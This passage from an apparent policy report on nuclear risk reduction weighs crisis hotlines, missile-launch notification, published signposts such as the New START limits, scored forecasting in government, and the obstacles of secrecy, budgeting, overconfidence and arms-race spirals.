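Direct communication links have the broadest expert support of any proposal. When Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters what to fund, both groups ranked a secure crisis network first, though some doubted that leaders would answer. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a modest practical step, in which China, Russia and the United States would notify one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States, and China voluntarily notified Washington and others of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

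China could also set up a round-the-clock centre like the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Moscow that the raised American alert was not aimed at Russia. This is good evidence that a link can carry reassurance, though relations between the two countries were fairly good at the time. When India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, their military operations chiefs spoke by hotline on the day the fighting stopped, but American diplomats were also pressing both sides, so the hotline's own effect is unclear.

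AI creates a new need for such links, because leaders may have to tell a genuine message from a fabricated one. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent has discussed a dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng in which the two countries could notify each other of AI threats. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The European Council on Foreign Relations expects Britain and France to be reluctant to join as well, though it thinks their participation might help persuade China.

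### Published signposts and scored forecasts

When a government publishes its signposts, rivals learn which of their actions would lead it to change its forces. The closest precedent is NATO's decision in December 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union had not given up its own missiles by then, so NATO began to deploy, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later the two sides agreed to eliminate all such missiles. Both advocates and critics of publishing signposts can cite the episode, since the published condition may have helped produce the treaty but also preceded one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War.

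A possible signpost today is the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers in the expired New START treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher. The United States, Russia and China could therefore promise to stay below it without giving up much. Without inspections, however, a country could declare a number just under the limit and secretly exceed it. Concealment is a bigger problem for signposts about submarine detection, because a rival who read them would know exactly which success to hide. Governments may do better to keep those signposts secret and record them where a later administration will find them.

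Officials could also make more use of scored forecasts. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020, and the British government opened a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, to its officials in 2020. In autumn 2022, nobody could score the 50 percent estimate of Russian nuclear use over Kherson, but US agencies could have scored forecasts on related questions that would soon be settled, such as whether Russia would move warheads out of storage. The results would have helped the White House judge how far to trust the people giving the estimate.

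The AI Futures Steering Committee could start with forecasts of AI progress, which experts have often underestimated. It could ask, for example, whether a Navy exercise will keep track of a missile submarine for a week by the end of 2028. This would cost little. Officials whose forecasts would be scored would probably object, as would agencies that fear a forecast could leak.

### What gets in the way

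Secrecy limits who can check the analysis. The National Academies' committee wrote its full study for restricted circulation. The first public version, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), has only one numbered conclusion in its chapter on strategy, that deterrence needs constant rethinking. The same chapter in the 2024 version has four, and the additions include the criticism of worst-case planning, the warning about leaders' lack of practice and the finding that the government could not carry out an integrated analysis. For about a year, outsiders could not read the conclusions most critical of official practice.

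Budgeting favours planning for a single expected future. In the submarine example, the option with the smallest regret has the government pay for designs and test sites that it never uses if the sea stays opaque. A minister would have to defend that spending every year against programmes that produce ships and jobs. Congress has also fixed the dates for the sea-launched cruise missile in law, which leaves the Navy less room to respond to signposts.

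Confidence helps people win arguments and attention. Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. An adviser who gives the president a range, or admits that he does not know, may lose the argument to one who sounds sure. Scoring forecasts for accuracy could change this only if agencies used the scores to decide whom to promote or send to the White House, and anyone who worked on rare events would build a record slowly.

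Rivals may also respond to a hedge as if it were a threat. If one country added 100 warheads in case its rival expanded, and each side then answered every increase with half as many warheads of its own, the two would eventually add 200 between them. If each answered with 90 percent as many, the total would be 1,000, and if each matched the other fully, the build-up would have no limit. Perry World House names American concern about China's build-up as one of the main obstacles to extending New START. It regards China's motives as uncertain, so the build-up may itself be a hedge.

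Measures that do not increase a country's ability to strike are less likely to start this cycle. For example, a risk reduction centre in Beijing or a test that exposes errors in American warning software would not threaten the other country's submarines or missiles. Perry World House sees AI as a promising subject for agreements partly because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could still apply to their systems for years.
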